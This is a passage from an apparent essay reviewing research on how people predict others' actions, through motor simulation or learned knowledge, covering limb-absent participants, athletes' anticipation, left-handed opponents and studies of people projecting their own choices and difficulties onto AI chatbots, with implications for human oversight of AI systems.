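The second experiment made the actions much harder to see. Participants saw only 12 moving dots, which marked an actor's head and main joints. Half of the 40 clips showed arm actions, such as playing the violin, and half showed actions recognisable from the legs, such as walking backwards. The seven participants who had legs but no typical arms recognised a median of 10 of the 20 arm actions and 18 of the 20 leg actions. The comparison group's medians were 14 and 17. The eighth participant, born without arms or legs, did worse than the comparison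 group on both.

To check that the arm actions weren't simply unfamiliar, the researchers showed them again as clear videos of an actor miming. Both groups then recognised nearly all of them. The difficulty arose when observers both couldn't make a movement themselves and had a poor view of it.

In 2016, three of the five participants did worse on arm actions shown as dots, but two did slightly better. Vannuscorps and Caramazza took those two as proof that vision alone is enough even in extreme conditions. They changed their minds in 2023, when they tested more participants and found that the group as a whole did clearly worse.

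The evidence is limited. A direct comparison of how many arm actions the two groups recognised gave only weak support for a difference, and the stronger result comes from comparing each group's arm and leg scores. Some participants may also have been able to simulate parts of the actions, because only three had no upper limbs. One had working hands attached close to the shoulders, and others had shortened arms or a few fingers.

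### Simulation as a backup

Vannuscorps and Caramazza propose that people normally recognise an action by sight. The visual system breaks the movement down into postures and motions, and compares these with descriptions of known actions stored in memory. If it finds a good match, the observer recognises the action quickly and effortlessly. The observer retrieves what they know about the action, such as its usual purpose and result, only after recognising it.

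If the visual system doesn't find a match, the observer's motor system could help in two ways. Inwardly imitating a movement may keep it in memory for longer, much as silently repeating a phone number does. In an earlier study, people born without upper limbs were worse than others at remembering hand postures, even for a few seconds. Imitation might also help the observer recognise the movement as one they make themselves. Vannuscorps and Caramazza compare this to patients who, after brain damage, can no longer recognise letters by sight but can identify a letter by tracing it and noticing what they are writing.

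A defender of a larger role for simulation could reply that people born without arms develop unusually good vision to compensate. In that case, they would show what brains can learn to do without simulation, but not how most brains work. Vannuscorps and Caramazza think such compensation is unlikely, partly because brain scans show that these people use the same network as others when they recognise actions. The researchers also point to people who lost the ability to act later in life. One patient, J.R., had a disease that gradually destroyed much of the brain's system for controlling movement. Over three years, J.R. found it increasingly hard to perform actions, but continued to recognise them as quickly and accurately as healthy people.

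*Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that some people who have been unable to move their face since birth are still good at recognising other people's expressions. Like the people born without arms, they show that simulation isn't necessary, though other people may still use it.

If the backup account is right, both methods could fail when a robot moves in an unfamiliar way. Its overseer would have no stored description to match the movement to, and imitation wouldn't help if no human body could make the movement. The overseer can still build up stored descriptions by watching the robot, even if they will never be able to move as it does. The people born without arms learned arm movements this way, though they had decades to do it.

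### People who move differently from each other

Autistic people on average move somewhat differently from non-autistic people. In 2016, Rosanna Edey and colleagues used this difference to test whether people better understand movements that resemble their own. They asked autistic and non-autistic adults to move triangles to act out interactions between characters, and had others judge what the characters were doing. Non-autistic observers were worse at interpreting animations made by autistic people than those made by non-autistic people.

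Psychologists had often attributed misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people to a deficit in autistic people. The non-autistic observers had trouble too, which suggests that some of the difficulty comes from the mismatch between the groups. This fits simulation well, because observers who ask what they would have meant by a movement will get the wrong answer if they would have moved the triangle differently to express the same thing. But non-autistic people have also seen fewer autistic people's movements, so unfamiliarity could explain the result too. The experiment therefore doesn't show which method of understanding the mismatch impairs.

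Autistic people also respond differently to robots. Wykowska and colleagues cite an experiment in which watching a robotic arm reach for an object influenced autistic children's own movements more than watching a human arm did. Most studies of non-autistic people find the reverse. *Atypical interference effect of action observation in autism spectrum conditions* also concerns differences in motor interference. Later studies have not supported an earlier proposal that a faulty mirror system causes autism. Because people respond differently to robots, the same robot may be easier for one overseer to follow than for another, and a movement can't simply be classed as human-like or non-humanlike.

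People also disagree about which movements look human. Abel, Kuz and colleagues (2020), in *Gender Effects in Observation of Robotic and Humanoid Actions*, showed 20 men and 20 women movements copied from a human arm and movements computed for a robot. The men rated the copied movements as clearly more human-like, while the women rated the two kinds about equally. The groups were small, and more of the men had technical jobs, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Still, the result suggests that designers can't rely on their own impression that a robot moves naturally.

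### What is left of the claims about mirror neurons

Early theories gave the mirror system a much larger role than these experiments support. According to Rizzolatti and colleagues' *direct-matching hypothesis*, the brain automatically translates an observed movement into the command for making it. The observer then understands the action because they know what they are doing when they make the same movement. In the strongest version, this was the only way to understand an action immediately, without working it out from other evidence.

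Supporters pointed to patients with motor system damage who had trouble recognising actions. But such damage usually extends to other parts of the brain, and many of these patients also had problems with attention or vision. Other patients, such as J.R., could recognise actions that they could no longer perform. These cases, together with those of people born without arms, rule out the strong version.

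Cecilia Heyes and Caroline Catmur reviewed a decade of research on mirror neurons in 2022 and reached a more modest conclusion. They found evidence that the brain areas involved help with low-level processing of actions, such as telling one type of grip from another, but not with higher-level interpretation, such as working out what someone intends. They also found good evidence that the motor system helps people distinguish speech sounds in noisy conditions, which resembles what Vannuscorps and Caramazza found with dots. They concluded that mirror neurons get their properties largely through learning, as people repeatedly see a movement while making it, which the experiments with the robotic claw also suggest.

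Motor simulation therefore plays a real but small part in supervision. It may help an overseer work out what a robot's gripper is doing from a blurred or partly blocked camera image, as long as the gripper moves somewhat like a hand. An overseer with a clear view of a familiar robot probably doesn't need it. Making robots accelerate and brake more like people should help in either case, because it also reveals earlier where an arm will stop.

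The evidence is much harder to apply to a software agent, which has no arm or joints and usually no visible movement. The motor system can respond even when no body is visible. In *Similar Sensorimotor Activations with and without Virtual Limbs During Action Execution*, brain activity did not differ significantly between people watching a virtual arm and people watching only a moving dot. But when a coding agent deletes a file, the observer doesn't have even a moving dot to translate into a movement.

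When people share a task with a machine, its part of the task may not affect their own responses as a human partner's would. In an experiment by Sebanz and colleagues, cues pointing to a human partner's button slowed people's own responses. In a version by Sahaï and colleagues, people responded to green circles while either a human partner or a computer responded to red ones, and the effect appeared only with the human. In another version, people sat next to a humanoid robot. The effect appeared when the experimenters had described the robot as intelligent and active, but not when they had described it as a machine that mechanically followed its program.

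So people's beliefs about a system can determine whether they represent its actions as they would a person's, at least in a simple button-pressing task. This effect should matter more to overseers of chatbots and coding agents than the effects of joints and speed profiles, since companies describe these systems as intelligent assistants. In the hand-opening experiments, by contrast, telling people that a robot controlled the human hand they saw made no difference.

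None of this shows whether people use their own decision-making to predict an agent's choices, since imagining what you would do about a failing test doesn't depend on being able to make a particular movement. But if predicting choices works the way predicting movements seems to, an overseer would rely on stored knowledge while the agent behaved in familiar ways, and would ask "What would I do?" when it did something they didn't recognise. They would then be using themselves as a model when the agent was least likely to resemble them.

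## Whether athletes anticipate opponents from playing or from watching

People born without arms have watched movements they can't make. Sport also separates seeing from doing, because some people spend years playing a game and others spend years watching it. Unlike the motor interference that some robots cause, sport tests prediction itself, because a goalkeeper who waits to see where the ball is going will often be too late.

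Researchers mostly study anticipation using *temporal occlusion*. They film an action, cut the clip before the outcome and ask the viewer what will happen. Moving the cut shows when useful information becomes available. If viewers can tell where a tennis serve will go from a clip that ends before the racket meets the ball, they must be using the server's movements. *Influence of sport expertise in facilitating and inhibiting the recognition* describes one of the first studies of this kind, in which experienced tennis players predicted the direction of serves much more accurately than less experienced ones. But experienced players have hit more serves and also seen more of them, so this comparison can't show which helped.

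### Players against coaches and journalists

To separate the effects of playing and watching, Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues (2008, *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players*) compared ten men from the Italian professional league with five coaches and five sports journalists. The coaches and journalists no longer played but watched basketball for about as many hours a week as the players did. The third group was ten students who had never played.

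Everyone watched free throws by a professional player, half of which missed. The researchers cut each throw at ten points, from 426 to 1,623 milliseconds after the start. The ball left the player's hand at 781 milliseconds. After each clip, viewers pressed a key for "in", "out" or "I don't know".

| Group | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Clip length after which right answers outnumbered "I don't know" |
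|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% | 568 ms |
| Coaches and journalists | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% | 710 ms |
| Novices | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% | 781 ms |

The players did better than the novices on each of the seven shortest clips, including those that ended before the ball left the hand. They also did better than the coaches and journalists at most clip lengths. The coaches and journalists were no more accurate than the novices at any length, despite having followed basketball professionally for 17 years on average.

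In a second experiment, the researchers gave viewers a magnetic pulse over the part of the brain that controls the right arm. The pulse makes muscles twitch, and a bigger twitch means the motor system was more excitable at that moment. Players, coaches and journalists all had bigger twitches while watching basketball shots than while watching soccer kicks or a still picture. Only the players responded differently to hits and misses. A muscle that moves the little finger twitched more when they watched a shot that was going to miss, but only when the clip ended just as the ball left the hand. At that moment, the angle of the shooter's little finger was the only difference the researchers could measure between hits and misses.

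That is a very close match, but it comes from one muscle at one clip length. In their review of this research, *Motor simulation in action prediction*, Mulligan and Hodges (2019) object that the coaches and journalists also had a motor response to basketball, although they predicted badly. The response might therefore be a by-product of watching that does not improve prediction.

The groups were also very small, and they differed in more than playing experience. The coaches and journalists were on average about nine years older than the players. People who are good at reading movements may be more likely to become professionals. The players may also have had more practice at predicting shots as well as taking them, because a player has to guess where a free throw will go to be ready for the rebound, whereas a journalist can wait and see.

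### A larger study that found no early advantage

Li and Feng (2020), in *The effects of sport expertise and shot results*, tested 88 men, of whom 30 played for a college team, 28 played for fun and 30 did no sport. College players did better than non-athletes (71% correct compared with 59%) only in the longest clips, where the ball was already falling towards the basket. When the clip ended at the top of the ball's flight or earlier, the groups didn't differ reliably.

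Li and Feng think the "I don't know" key may explain the conflict with the Italian results. Their viewers had to choose between "in" and "out", so a random guess would be right half the time. In the earlier experiment, a novice who pressed "I don't know" got no credit. But this can't account for the whole gap. If everyone in that experiment had guessed at random instead of pressing "I don't know", the players would have been right about 81% of the time, the coaches and journalists 63%, and the novices 65%.

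Li and Feng also showed new frames less often, every 167 milliseconds compared with every 71 in the study by Aglioti and colleagues, which could easily hide a small finger movement. And college players may lack a skill that professionals have. Li and Feng's results suggest that the early advantage is hard to find outside the elite. They don't contradict the claim that playing teaches more than watching, because the study had no group of coaches or journalists.

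Free throws may also be unusually hard to predict. As Li and Feng point out, tennis players usually decide where to serve before they start, and their posture can reveal the decision. A basketball player taking a free throw always intends to score, so knowing the intention doesn't help predict whether the shot will go in.

### Expecting the ball to go in

Someone who predicted free throws purely from the shooter's intention would expect every one to go in, and skilled players do lean that way. In a later experiment, reported in *The Effect of Judgement Bias on Cue Utilization for Shot Prediction*, Li and Feng (2021) showed 22 college players and 20 non-athletes clips of only the shooting movement. The players answered "in" almost as often for shots that missed (77.5%) as for shots that went in (79.5%). The non-athletes answered "in" for 60.5% of the misses and 65.5% of the shots that went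 in.

Researchers separate skill from bias in such data using signal detection theory. Let H be the proportion of successful shots that a viewer calls "in", and F the proportion of misses that the viewer calls "in". Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0. A viewer who can't tell hits from misses has a d′ of 0, and one who favours "in" has a negative c. The averages above give a d′ of only about 0.07 for the players and 0.13 for the non-athletes, so hardly anyone could tell at this stage. Their c values are about −0.79 and −0.33. The players did better on successful shots and worse on misses because they said "in" more often.

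Players have a similar bias about their own shots. In *Influence of skill level on predicting the success* (Maglott, Chiasson and Shull, 2019), college and recreational players took free throws while hearing noise and wearing glasses that blocked their sight once the ball was in the air. The college players correctly predicted 82% of the shots they made but only 41% of those they missed, which is below the 50% expected from a coin toss. They were not reliably better than the recreational players at telling makes from misses.

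Each of those players took only 30 shots under these conditions. Junge-Bornholt, Wachsmann and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome prediction abilities of basketball players shooting free throws*, had 19 experienced players take 500 free throws each and predict every second one with sight and sound blocked. The researchers compared each player's accuracy with a chance level that allowed for bias. For example, a player who scores 70% of the time and predicts a hit 80% of the time would be right 62% of the time by chance (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). The players beat their own chance levels, so they knew something about how each throw had gone. They were still biased towards "hit", which they said faster and louder than "miss".

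Simulation could explain why players expect other people's shots to succeed, since their own usually do. Mulligan and Hodges warn that an expert watching a novice may wrongly predict the result the expert would have achieved. But learned knowledge could produce the same bias. The college players in Maglott and colleagues' study made 65% of their free throws in a test before the experiment, so expecting success is sensible on a real court and a mistake only in a laboratory where half the shots miss. Li and Feng prefer a third explanation, that athletes are motivated to look for success. Whatever its cause, the bias would be a serious weakness in overseers because they most need to foresee failures.

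### Keeping the throwing arm busy

Comparing players with non-players can't show what players are doing while they predict. A more direct test is to occupy the motor system with another task and measure how much worse the predictions get.

Mulligan, Lohse and Hodges (2016), in *An action-incongruent secondary task modulates prediction accuracy in experienced performers*, had people watch clips that ended early and predict where a dart would land. When experienced dart players had to push with their right arm while predicting, their accuracy fell to the level of novices. Listening for tones, which also takes attention, didn't have this effect. Neither task changed the novices' accuracy.

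*Concurrent Imitative Movement During Action Observation Facilitates Accuracy of Outcome Prediction* (Unenaka, Ikudome and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar effect in basketball. Flicking the right wrist as fast as possible made 12 skilled players worse at predicting free throws, but not 12 less skilled men. The less skilled men predicted better when they copied the shooter's wrist movement as they watched.

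Skilled players still differ from novices in many ways, so Mulligan, Lohse and Hodges next controlled how people acquired their skill. In *Evidence for dual mechanisms of action prediction dependent on acquired visual-motor experiences* (2016), one group practised throwing darts. Another group never threw, but learned to match pictures of throws with where the darts landed. Both groups got better at predicting where darts would land. The researchers then had them push with one arm while they predicted. Pushing with the right arm reduced the throwers' accuracy by 21%, while pushing with the left reduced it by less than 1%. The picture group's accuracy fell by about 3%, which was not a significant change.

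This is good evidence that people who learn by doing use their own motor system to predict, because if the push had merely distracted them, it shouldn't have mattered which arm they used. The experiment is equally good evidence that people can learn to predict a movement without using their motor system this way, since the group that never threw improved about as much.

How people watch seems to matter, too. In an earlier experiment that Mulligan and Hodges describe, people who only watched dart throws did not get better at predicting them, but people who threw darts without being able to see, and then learned where each one had landed, did. In the later experiment, the group that learned to predict throws without throwing had practised linking each throw to its result. A lack of such practice might explain why the coaches and journalists did so badly with free throws. They had watched a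 great deal of basketball, but perhaps had seldom predicted a shot and then checked whether they were right.

More recently, Mulligan, Scott and Hodges (2025), in *Evidence for the dominance of visual-perceptual mechanisms of action prediction*, had 40 people practise on two separate days, once by throwing darts and once by watching throws and predicting the outcomes. Those who threw first predicted better afterwards, except when their right arm was busy. After they had also practised by watching, a busy arm no longer affected their predictions. It never affected the predictions of those who watched first, even after a day of throwing, and they were more accurate overall.

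So people who start by simulating can learn to predict without it. A day of prediction practice was enough for these people, at least for a simple throw and with no need to react quickly. Mulligan and Hodges suspect people may still rely on simulation when time is short, as it usually is in a match.

Simulation can also mislead. In an experiment that Mulligan and Hodges review, Enzo Tomeo and colleagues edited videos of penalty kicks so that the ball sometimes went a different way from the one the kicker's body suggested. These videos fooled skilled kickers more often than they fooled goalkeepers or novices. Goalkeepers have watched many kicks from the goal, which may have helped them ignore the kicker's body and follow the ball.

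### Left-handed opponents

If people predict movements with their own motor system, left-handed tennis players should be good at predicting left-handed opponents. If familiarity matters more, they should find left-handers as difficult as everyone else does, because they too face mostly right-handed opponents. Mulligan and Hodges have preliminary evidence from darts for the motor explanation. People who practised throwing with one hand got better at predicting throws only in videos where the thrower seemed to use the same hand.

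*The advantage of being left-handed in interactive sports* (Hagemann, 2009) tested this with 54 left-handed and 54 right-handed men. A third of each group played in the national league, a third in local leagues, and the rest were novices. They watched tennis strokes in clips that ended as the racket met the ball, and predicted where the ball would go. Left-handers might hit the ball in ways that are harder to read, so Hagemann also showed every clip in mirror image, so that each stroke appeared once as a right-hander's and once as a left-hander's.

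All three skill levels predicted right-handed strokes better than left-handed ones. Left-handed viewers had about as much trouble with left-handed strokes as right-handed viewers did, according to the summary in *Accuracy of Outcome Anticipation, But Not Gaze Behavior, Differs* (Loffing, Sölter and colleagues, 2015). Being able to hit a left-handed forehand evidently didn't help left-handers much in predicting one.

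*The negative frequency-dependent perceptual advantage of left-handers in sport* (Hagemann and Ziegler, 2005), a conference poster on a test of the same design, even reports that people were slightly better at predicting players who use the opposite hand to their own. The results also count against a defence of simulation in which people copy an opponent as if looking in a mirror, where a left-hander's racket is on the same side as a right-handed viewer's. If people did this, right-handed viewers should have done better against left-handers, but they did worse.

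The gap between left- and right-handed strokes was largest among the experts, probably because thousands of hours against mostly right-handed opponents had taught them details that didn't carry over to the mirror image. A simple lack of exposure can't be the reason, since the experts had probably met more left-handers than the novices had.

Loffing and colleagues found the same difficulty in handball. They showed 19 goalkeepers and 19 other men clips of penalty throws, again with mirrored copies, that stopped just before the ball left the hand. Both groups predicted left-handed throws less accurately than right-handed ones. Eye tracking gave no sign that they looked in the wrong places when the thrower was left-handed. Participants seemed to see the same information but were less able to interpret it.

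Left-handers aren't rare in handball. They made up between a quarter and nearly half of the top scorers at the world championships from 2005 to 2015. Regularly facing an unusual kind of opponent may therefore not be enough to learn to anticipate them. However, all of these goalkeepers were right-handed, so their own repertoire of movements could have contributed to the difficulty.

Targeted practice seems to work. Loffing and colleagues describe an experiment by Jörg Schorer and others in which novices spent three sessions predicting penalties thrown only by left-handers or only by right-handers. Each group got better at predicting throws from the hand it had practised against.

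### Studying opponents on video

If unfamiliarity gives left-handers an advantage, they should lose it once opponents have the means to study them. Loffing, Hagemann and Strauss (2012), in *Left-Handedness in Professional and Amateur Tennis*, looked for this decline in nearly four decades of world rankings. The share of left-handers among the top ten men and women fell steadily up to 2011. In the men's top 100, it rose until around the 1990s and then fell. Left-handed men were more common near the top of the rankings than further down in the early years, but not by the end of the period.

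Among German amateurs, by contrast, left-handers were still more common at higher levels of play. Loffing, Hagemann and Strauss suggest that professionals have learned to cope with left-handers because they and their coaches can now study videos and statistics of each opponent before a match, something amateurs can rarely do. This fits the training experiment, but nobody has tested it directly, and the researchers didn't measure how much video any player watched. A top ten also contains so few left-handers that one or two careers can change the trend. Rafael Nadal, for example, was the only left-handed man to reach a Grand Slam final between 2006 and 2011.

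Left-handers may still have some advantage. The same paper cites an analysis of Grand Slam matches from 2005 to 2008, in which right-handed men were about 5.9% less likely to win against a left-hander, after allowing for differences in quality. *The advantage of lefties in one-on-one sports* (Fagan, Haugh and Cooper, 2018) reports that about 15% of professional tennis players are left-handed, compared with 11% of the general population. Some of this advantage could come from unusual angles and spin, which are hard to return even when a player anticipates them.

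Left-handed viewers gained little from being left-handed, which is encouraging for people who supervise AI systems. An overseer may benefit more from predicting what a system will do in recordings, and checking the answers, than from being able to act like it. But years of experience with ordinary cases might widen the gap between how well an overseer predicts those cases and how well they predict unusual ones.

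A left-handed tennis player is only a mildly unfamiliar agent. The player has a human body, obeys the same rules and wants to win the point, and a left-hander's stroke looks much like a right-hander's in a mirror. Opponents only have to learn to recognize a familiar aim in a reversed movement. An AI system could also pursue an aim that its overseer hasn't thought of, and no one can produce recordings of such a system by flipping a video of a person. Athletes also find out within seconds whether they anticipated correctly, while many overseers don't.

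## Whether people project themselves onto AI systems, and what it costs them

If people predict AI systems by simulation, their mistakes should lean towards what they would do themselves. Economists have looked for this pattern in people's predictions about chatbots. They use *anthropomorphic projection* to mean expecting an AI system to choose or perform as people in general do, and *self-projection* to mean expecting it to choose as you would yourself. For example, a miser prone only to anthropomorphic projection would expect a chatbot to be as generous as the average person, while one prone to self-projection would expect it to be miserly.

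### Predicting how a chatbot will divide money

For *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) recruited 300 people in the United States in January 2025. Each person first made nine choices for small amounts of real money, such as how many tokens to bet, how many to give to a stranger, and whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. They then predicted the average choice of an AI chatbot making the same decisions for a busy user. They saw the chatbot's exact instructions and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the actual average, which came from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

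In one problem, the chooser had 100 tokens, and the stranger received two tokens for each one the chooser gave away. People gave 28.92 tokens on average and predicted that the chatbot would give 32.61. GPT-4o gave 64.02. To measure how well people predicted GPT-4o, He and colleagues compared two distances, from the average prediction to the AI's choice and from the average prediction to the average human choice:

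relative accuracy = 1 − |prediction − AI| / (|prediction − AI| + |prediction − human|)

= 1 − 31.41 / (31.41 + 3.69) ≈ 0.105

This measure is 1 if the average prediction equals the AI's choice, and 0 if it equals the average human choice. Across the nine problems it ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so people expected GPT-4o to choose much as people do. For one of the bets, even this low score overstates how well people predicted. On average, people bet 32 of their 100 tokens and predicted that GPT-4o would bet 36, but it bet only 12. The formula still gives 0.15 because it ignores whether the prediction was above or below the human average.

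To measure self-projection, He and colleagues fitted a line to each problem:

prediction = α + ρ × (own choice − average human choice) + error

The slope ρ is 0 if people's predictions are unrelated to their own choices, and 1 if their predictions rise by one token for each extra token they give. It ranged from 0.15 in the prisoner's dilemma to 0.49 in the problem where the stranger received double. On the fitted line for the doubling problem, a person who gave nothing predicted that the chatbot would give about 18 tokens, and a person who gave 50 predicted about 43, though the correct answer for both was 64. In the prisoner's dilemma, the slope means that people who cooperated expected the chatbot to cooperate about 15 percentage points more often than people who defected did.

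To check whether participants were just repeating their earlier answers, He and colleagues also asked them to predict how the chatbot would divide 200 tokens, a choice none of them had made themselves. People who had given more in the other giving problems again predicted a more generous chatbot. Their choices in any one of those problems explained 11% to 18% of the variation in these predictions, while their choices in either betting problem explained less than 4%. People therefore seem to have attributed their own generosity to the chatbot, rather than just repeating a number they remembered.

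### What went into the predictions

He and colleagues combine the two measures in a model of what people expect. Writing r for relative accuracy, its terms rearrange to

prediction = ρ × own choice + r × AI's choice + (1 − ρ − r) × average human choice

In the problem where the stranger received double, people's own choices had a weight of 0.49 in their predictions of GPT-4o's choice, the average person's choice had 0.40, and GPT-4o's real choice had 0.11. If people had started from their own choice and corrected it using what they knew about GPT-4o, the average person's choice would have had no weight. For every problem, He and colleagues could reject that possibility.

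Simulation theory predicts the weight on people's own choices, but people could also have applied a rule that others are like themselves, as with the "Repent" sign. The weight on the average person looks more like general knowledge about people, although it could also come from people who simulated and then adjusted because they knew their own choice was unusual. The weights don't show how people reached their predictions.

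In September 2025, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 new people, who predicted the average choice of the other participants instead of a chatbot's. The slopes ranged from 0.22 to 0.59. On average, the slope for the chatbot was 87% of the slope for people, so participants projected themselves onto both to a similar degree. In 2022, Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues had proposed that people have the illusion that they understand human decisions better than an algorithm's, because they project their own way of deciding onto other people more than onto algorithms. The slopes were indeed somewhat higher for people in most problems, but the difference was small.

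But people predicted each other much more accurately. When the stranger received double, the new group gave 20.66 tokens on average and predicted that others would give 24.52, an error of about 4 tokens, compared with 31 when predicting GPT-4o. This fits Goldman's conditions for an accurate simulation, but participants also knew far more about people than about GPT-4o, so unfamiliarity could also explain the difference.

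Experience with AI did not seem to help. People who used generative AI at least two days a week projected themselves about as much as everyone else and predicted no more accurately, and the same was true of people with paid subscriptions. Spending longer on a prediction was associated with only slightly less self-projection. The lack of benefit from experience is weaker evidence that people can't learn to predict AI than it appears, because using a chatbot to write emails gives no practice at predicting how it would divide money. Unlike the people who learned to predict dart throws, these participants had probably never checked such predictions against the results.

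He and colleagues also didn't tell participants which model they were predicting. This matters because the three other models they tested often chose very differently from GPT-4o:

| Decision | People's average | People's prediction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 | 31 | 89 | 0 |
| Tokens given, out of 100, if the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 | 23 | 100 | 87 |
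| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 | 21 | 100 | 32 |
| Rate of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 93% | 0% | 50% |

No single prediction could have been right for all four. Someone who knows only that the chooser is "an AI chatbot" has little reason to expect 0 tokens rather than 89, and it is not foolish to guess that it will act like an average person. That guess was nearly right for the smaller models on some decisions. The finding of anthropomorphic projection therefore applies mainly to GPT-4o, an older model that had to answer without reasoning first. He and colleagues accept that newer models may come closer to what people expect.

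Self-projection depends less on which model people are predicting. People with different tastes expected the same system to choose different numbers, so most of them had to be wrong whatever it chose. He et al. expect this to continue as models improve.

### How a better AI system can leave its users worse off

He and colleagues used their model to work out how projection would affect someone who can delegate a decision to an AI agent. The person can instead study the problem, which takes effort but leads to the right choice, or choose without studying it. The loss from a wrong choice is the square of its distance from the right one. Suppose that the average loss from choosing without studying is 1, and that the agent's choice is always a distance b from the right one. The actual loss from delegating is then b², but someone with a relative accuracy of r thinks the agent's choice is only r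 × b away and expects a loss of r²b².

Suppose r is 0.2, about the highest value in the experiment, and a company replaces its agent with a slightly better one.

| Agent | Real distance | Distance the user expects | Cost the user expects | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 5.1 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 26.01 |
| New | 4.9 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 24.01 |

The user never delegates to the old agent, because choosing without studying loses only 1. The new agent looks slightly better than that, so the user delegates whenever studying would mean a loss of more than 0.96. They then lose 24 when they could have lost no more than 1. The upgrade harms the user only because they start delegating, so a user who knew the real distances would use neither agent and lose nothing from the upgrade. If the agent improved until its choices were less than 1 away from the right ones, delegating really would be better than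 choosing without studying.

Self-projection can also leave people with more unusual tastes better off. Suppose now that the agent always chooses what the average person would want. A user whose ideal choice is a distance θ from the average one loses θ² by delegating, but expects to lose only (1 − ρ)²θ². With ρ at 0.4, a user who is 1.6 away from the average expects to lose 0.92, so they sometimes delegate, and each time they lose 2.56. A user who is 1.7 away expects to lose 1.04 and never delegates. The second user ends up better off because they realise that the agent doesn't suit them.

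These results come from a model whose users never learn from their losses, and the experiment measured what people predicted, not whether they delegated. A real user who lost 24 would probably stop delegating if they found out. But many people delegate a decision because they don't want to examine it, and an overseer who approves an agent's work without checking it is in a similar position. For such an overseer, an upgrade may be dangerous even if the new version is better at everything.

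### Expecting AI to find the same tasks hard

Many of the tasks that people delegate have right answers, unlike deciding how much money to give a stranger. For these tasks, an overseer has to predict whether the system will succeed. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people expect AI to struggle with the same tasks that humans do.

They took 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from international school tests and measured the difficulty of each by the share of adults who got it wrong. They then gave the problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. It solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average adult. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, a pattern none of the human test-takers showed.

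Next, 911 people tried to solve some of these problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. They gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. Their estimates were too high for easy problems and too low for hard ones. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of adults who failed a problem, the estimates for ChatGPT fell by about 3 points. In a separate group that made predictions about a randomly chosen person, the estimates fell by more than 6 points for the same increase.

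Participants seem to have thought of ChatGPT as someone who is very good at maths. Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the tenth of the second group who had the highest opinion of the person they were predicting, and found that their estimates fell with difficulty almost exactly as other people's estimates for ChatGPT did. So people may not be projecting human difficulty onto AI only partly, as the previous result might suggest.

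They also learned from ChatGPT's answers as they would from a person's. They raised their estimate of its chances on another problem more when it solved a hard problem than an easy one, and lowered it more when it failed an easy problem than a hard one. This makes sense for people, since someone who can't subtract probably can't do algebra. But for this version of ChatGPT, failing an easy problem didn't predict worse performance on other problems than failing a hard one did.

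It isn't clear whether this counts as simulation. Participants had just tried each problem, so they could have used their own struggle as a guide. But they also knew from school which kinds of problems most people find hard, and could have applied that knowledge without thinking about themselves.

#### Sixty rounds of feedback

If the mistake comes from unfamiliarity, feedback should correct it. In August 2024, Dreyfuss and Raux had people assign 60 maths problems, one at a time, to either a human or an AI, and told them after each problem whether their choice had solved it. Half the problems were at grade-school level, where humans were right 78% of the time, and half at high-school level, where humans were right 23% of the time. The AI was right 66% of the time at both levels, so the best plan was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI.

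For 59 participants, the AI was called Morgan, had a human-like logo and typed out its sample answers. For another 58, it was presented simply as a "black box". Everyone then chose who would solve a final set of 10 easy and 10 hard problems. In the Morgan group, 34% assigned all 20 problems to the AI and 55% chose the best plan, compared with 15% and 73% in the black box group.

Dreyfuss and Raux offer an explanation for why people would give the AI every problem. Someone who thinks the same problems are hard for everyone will rank humans and AI on a single scale of ability. When they see the AI beat humans on hard problems, they conclude that it must also beat them on easy ones. The opposite mistake, giving it none, is even harder to correct, because people then never find out how well it would have done.

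Still, more than half of participants in both groups ended up with the best plan, even though it makes no sense if ability is measured on a single scale. Everyone practiced before making the final choice, so the experiment doesn't show how much the feedback helped. The mistake also did little harm here. Giving the AI all 20 problems would solve 13.2 of them on average, compared with 14.4 for the best plan.

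The effect of the name and logo is less certain than these percentages make it seem. In an earlier sample of 309 people, participants were again less likely to give everything to the black box than to Morgan, but the black-box group was no more likely to choose the best plan. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants had misjudged which problems humans find hard, so for the second sample they labelled the problems by school level. If the effect is real, it supports the idea that an overseer's mistakes depend partly on how human a system seems.

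#### Unreasonable mistakes

Projection can also lead people to give up on a system that works well. Dreyfuss and Raux studied Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData. Dewey is usually accurate, but it sometimes answers a different question from the one the parent asked. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is as useless as one about brands of baby food, but a person might easily make the first mistake and would hardly ever make the second.

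The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents real mistakes by the chatbot Dewey. About half saw mistakes that a reasonable person might make, and the others saw equally useless answers that no reasonable person would give. The unreasonable mistakes reduced trust by 75% more than the reasonable ones did. Afterwards, 39% of the people who saw unreasonable mistakes chose a link to Dewey over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw reasonable mistakes. Few people in either group went on to use Dewey, but those who saw reasonable mistakes were more than twice as likely to.

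An overseer is sometimes right to distrust a system after it makes a bizarre mistake, because the mistake may be a sign that the system will fail in other ways the overseer wouldn't think of. But the mistake is poor evidence of how often the system fails.

#### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the same problem across 79 kinds of task, from law to logic puzzles. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates, so the researchers concentrated on pairs where people were likely to change them.

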